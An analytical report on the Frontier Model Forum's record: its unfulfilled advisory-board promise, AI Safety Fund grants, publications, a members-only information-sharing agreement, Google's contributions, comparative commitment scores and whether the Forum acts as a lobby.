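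The Forum's member companies appear to have broken their promise to create an advisory board. In October 2023 they repeated the promise, again for "the coming months". An early version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* includes a statement that a global advisory board, with leaders from academia and civil society, will inform the Forum's work, but the current version omits it. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, all from member companies, and no advisers. There is no public sign that the Forum ever appointed any advisers. This is good evidence that it did not, because a board meant to bring in outside views would probably have been announced.

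There is also no public record of the promised consultation on the Forum's design, though private meetings might not have left one. The Forum has since consulted outsiders on the content of its work, for example by inviting biosafety experts to its working groups.

Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the Forum to six members. The Forum says that, like all members, they had to show that they were developing or deploying frontier models and had a record of building in safety measures. It still had only those six members in June 2026, and it does not say whether anyone else has applied.

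The founders' definition of a frontier model, taken literally, excluded every model they were selling at the time. The Forum now uses a looser definition, which includes any model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

### The AI Safety Fund

The founders and several philanthropic donors announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with over $10 million for independent research. The annual report puts the total at $12 million. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients that the fund had approached directly, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The second gave over $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The fund chose them from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

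The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, slightly less than the "more than $10m" that the Forum says it has allocated. Administrative costs or other grants could explain the difference, but the Forum gives no breakdown. The second round took about a year, from a call for proposals in late 2024 to awards in November 2025. By then, the institute that ran the fund had announced that it was closing, and the Forum had taken over the fund.

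The money has funded useful research. One grantee, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of whether a model can help troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Another, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to test whether models could assist attacks that use bacteria.

The Forum exaggerated when it called the fund an important part of fulfilling the White House commitment on outside reports of flaws. Unlike the bounties and prizes specified in the commitment, a research grant doesn't reward someone for finding a flaw in Gemini and reporting it to Google.

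### Publications

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports up to July 2026. Only two briefs appeared in the first year, one defining red-teaming and one on measuring the computing power used in training. Later papers cover subjects such as biological risk thresholds, security for AI agents and assessments by outsiders. This is a substantial body of work on best practices, but most of it appeared after the year the founders had planned for.

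Forum membership and published advice do not ensure that companies act well. On 18 March 2025 the Forum published a brief on which results of biological safety tests developers should share with the public, which only with trusted experts, and which with nobody. A week later Google, a member for nearly two years, released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. The brief covered what to disclose rather than when, so Google's delay in reporting did not necessarily go against it.

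The Forum has only partly delivered the public library of evaluations and benchmarks that its founders promised. Anyone can read its papers about evaluations, but access to the tests themselves is more limited. SecureBio's test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, and in December 2025 the Nemesys prompts were awaiting a review of whether publication would be dangerous. This caution is sensible, since a public collection of questions about biological weapons could help people who would misuse it, but it is a weaker explanation for why the Forum has no library of safer tests.

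The Forum has largely dropped its fourth aim, using AI to address social problems. The founders left it out of their plan for the first year, and the Forum's current mission covers only the other three aims. A November 2024 brief on AI for cyber defence comes closest to the fourth, because the founders had listed "combating cyber threats" among the uses they wanted to support.

### Information sharing

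The founders promised secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about risks. Twenty months later, in March 2025, all six members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that only members could take part. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public. Outsiders therefore cannot see whether or how the Forum enforces it.

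In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum gave no figures and did not say which company had shared what.

The Forum had not yet extended its information-sharing arrangement to governments. The February update describes a pilot with other AI companies as a coming priority, and further channels with governments as something to build "as needed". Individual companies brief governments themselves, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) calls for clearer legal protections to encourage this, but these briefings do not replace the shared system the founders promised. The founders were late in setting up sharing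 between companies, and there is no public evidence that they have set up sharing with governments.

### Google's share of the work

Google helped found the Forum, pays dues, contributed to the safety fund and signed the sharing agreement. The Forum does not publish its membership fees, but its reported totals are consistent with a flat fee of $500,000 per member. It received $2 million in dues in its first tax year, when it had four members for most of that period, and reported revenue of $3 million for 2025, when it had six. The Forum names the donors to the safety fund but not the amounts they gave, so Google's share of the funding is unknown.

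There is little public information about staff time either. The tax return lists Nicklas Lundblad, evidently Google's first appointee to the board, as working an average of one hour a week for the Forum. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind now holds the seat. The return lists the same figure for the other company directors, so it may be nominal. It also excludes the time of any experts Google may have sent to working groups.

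In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a method for rating jailbreaks that could help cyberattackers, and it is accepting public comments until 21 December. The method scores how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely that capability applies, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. The Forum's list of publications does not credit individual companies, but in its announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, Larter says Google DeepMind was glad to have contributed. Google's own reward scheme still doesn't pay people who find jailbreaks.

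There is less evidence that Google has shared information about risks. Before the 2025 agreement, the Forum passed on Anthropic's published warnings about jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports. Google may have received these, but it supplied neither. According to a secondhand account of Bloomberg's reporting, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began using the Forum in April 2026 to share methods for detecting when Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. If that is accurate, Google does share information, at least about a problem that also threatens its business.

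### Do members behave better?

In their study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues found that the Forum's six members averaged 74.4% and the ten other signatories averaged 40.7%. Every member scored higher than every non-member. Membership might improve conduct, since safety staff can learn from their counterparts and point to what rivals are doing, but the gap could exist without any such effect.

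One reason is that the Forum selects companies for the conduct that earns points in the study. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, applicants must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, have safety reviews that can delay a release, and support outside research. The study covered evidence through the end of 2024, when Amazon and Meta had been members for only seven months. Both scored 66.7%, compared with 53.3% for IBM, the highest-scoring non-member. Amazon and Meta had probably done much of the work behind their scores before they joined.

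The members are also large developers of frontier models, with more reason than most companies to run safety tests and more staff to write about them. Size alone does not explain the scores, since Nvidia scored 50% and Apple came last with 13.3%. But some commitments suit frontier developers better. All ten non-members scored zero on protecting model weights, a commitment that Wang and colleagues consider a poor fit for companies that largely do not develop models. The mismatch sometimes helped non-members, because some of them received the watermarking points by default, as Anthropic did.

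The effect of Forum membership is hard to separate from that of signing early, because all six members were among the seven companies that signed in July. Those seven averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the companies that signed in September. The only July signatory outside the Forum, the startup Inflection, scored 36.7%. This suggests that signing early was not enough to produce a high score, though one company is too small a sample to be sure.

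Google also received two points solely for belonging to the Forum. If all six members did, removing those points would lower their average to about 68% and narrow the gap only from 34 percentage points to 27.

Wang and colleagues note that the Forum has published technical reports intended partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. But the first appeared in April 2025, after the study's cutoff for evidence, so the reports cannot have raised the scores. The sharing agreement also came too late to affect them. A better test would compare companies before and after they joined, but Wang and colleagues scored each company only once.

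### Was it a lobby?

On the day of the launch, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called the Forum possibly the first true AI lobby. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told him that any organisation's attempt to influence policy can count as lobbying. Fagan expected lawmakers to be cautious but also to use the Forum's expertise, since the companies would always know more about the technology than regulators. He thought policymakers were responsible for preventing undue influence.

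Other critics feared that the Forum would delay laws. In *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up*, Zakrzewski and Tiku reported that consumer advocates complained that self-regulation distracts policymakers from legislation. PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'* relayed a similar charge from the Financial Times that the companies wanted to avoid stronger regulation.

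The founders said their purpose was safe and responsible development, but they were also open about their interest in policy. They announced that the Forum would support and "feed into" government initiatives, including the G7's work on AI.

The Forum says it does not lobby. Its first tax return supports this in a narrow sense, reporting only in-house lobbying costs of $2,000 or less. But the Forum can try to influence policy without spending much, and between September 2024 and March 2026 it sent five formal comments to US government bodies, on subjects including chemical and biological risks, testing standards and the national AI Action Plan.

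Meserole also testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026, saying he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Yet he told policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, including the Forum's own, rather than create entirely new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export law, and said efforts to protect critical infrastructure would fail without action against distillation.

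These are policy recommendations, and some of them would benefit the Forum's members commercially. By Fagan's broad definition, this is lobbying. But none of it shows that the Forum weakened or delayed a law, which is the critics' larger charge. Its members can also lobby for themselves, so the strength of a law would not prove whether the Forum had taken part in the debate or influenced the outcome.

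Google and two of the Forum's other co-founders, OpenAI and Anthropic, now seem to want a body with a stronger role. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a September report by The Information that the three companies plan to set up a self-regulator by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Nick Clegg, who welcomed Meta's entry into the Forum in 2024 as a Meta executive, was among those who criticised industry self-policing in September.
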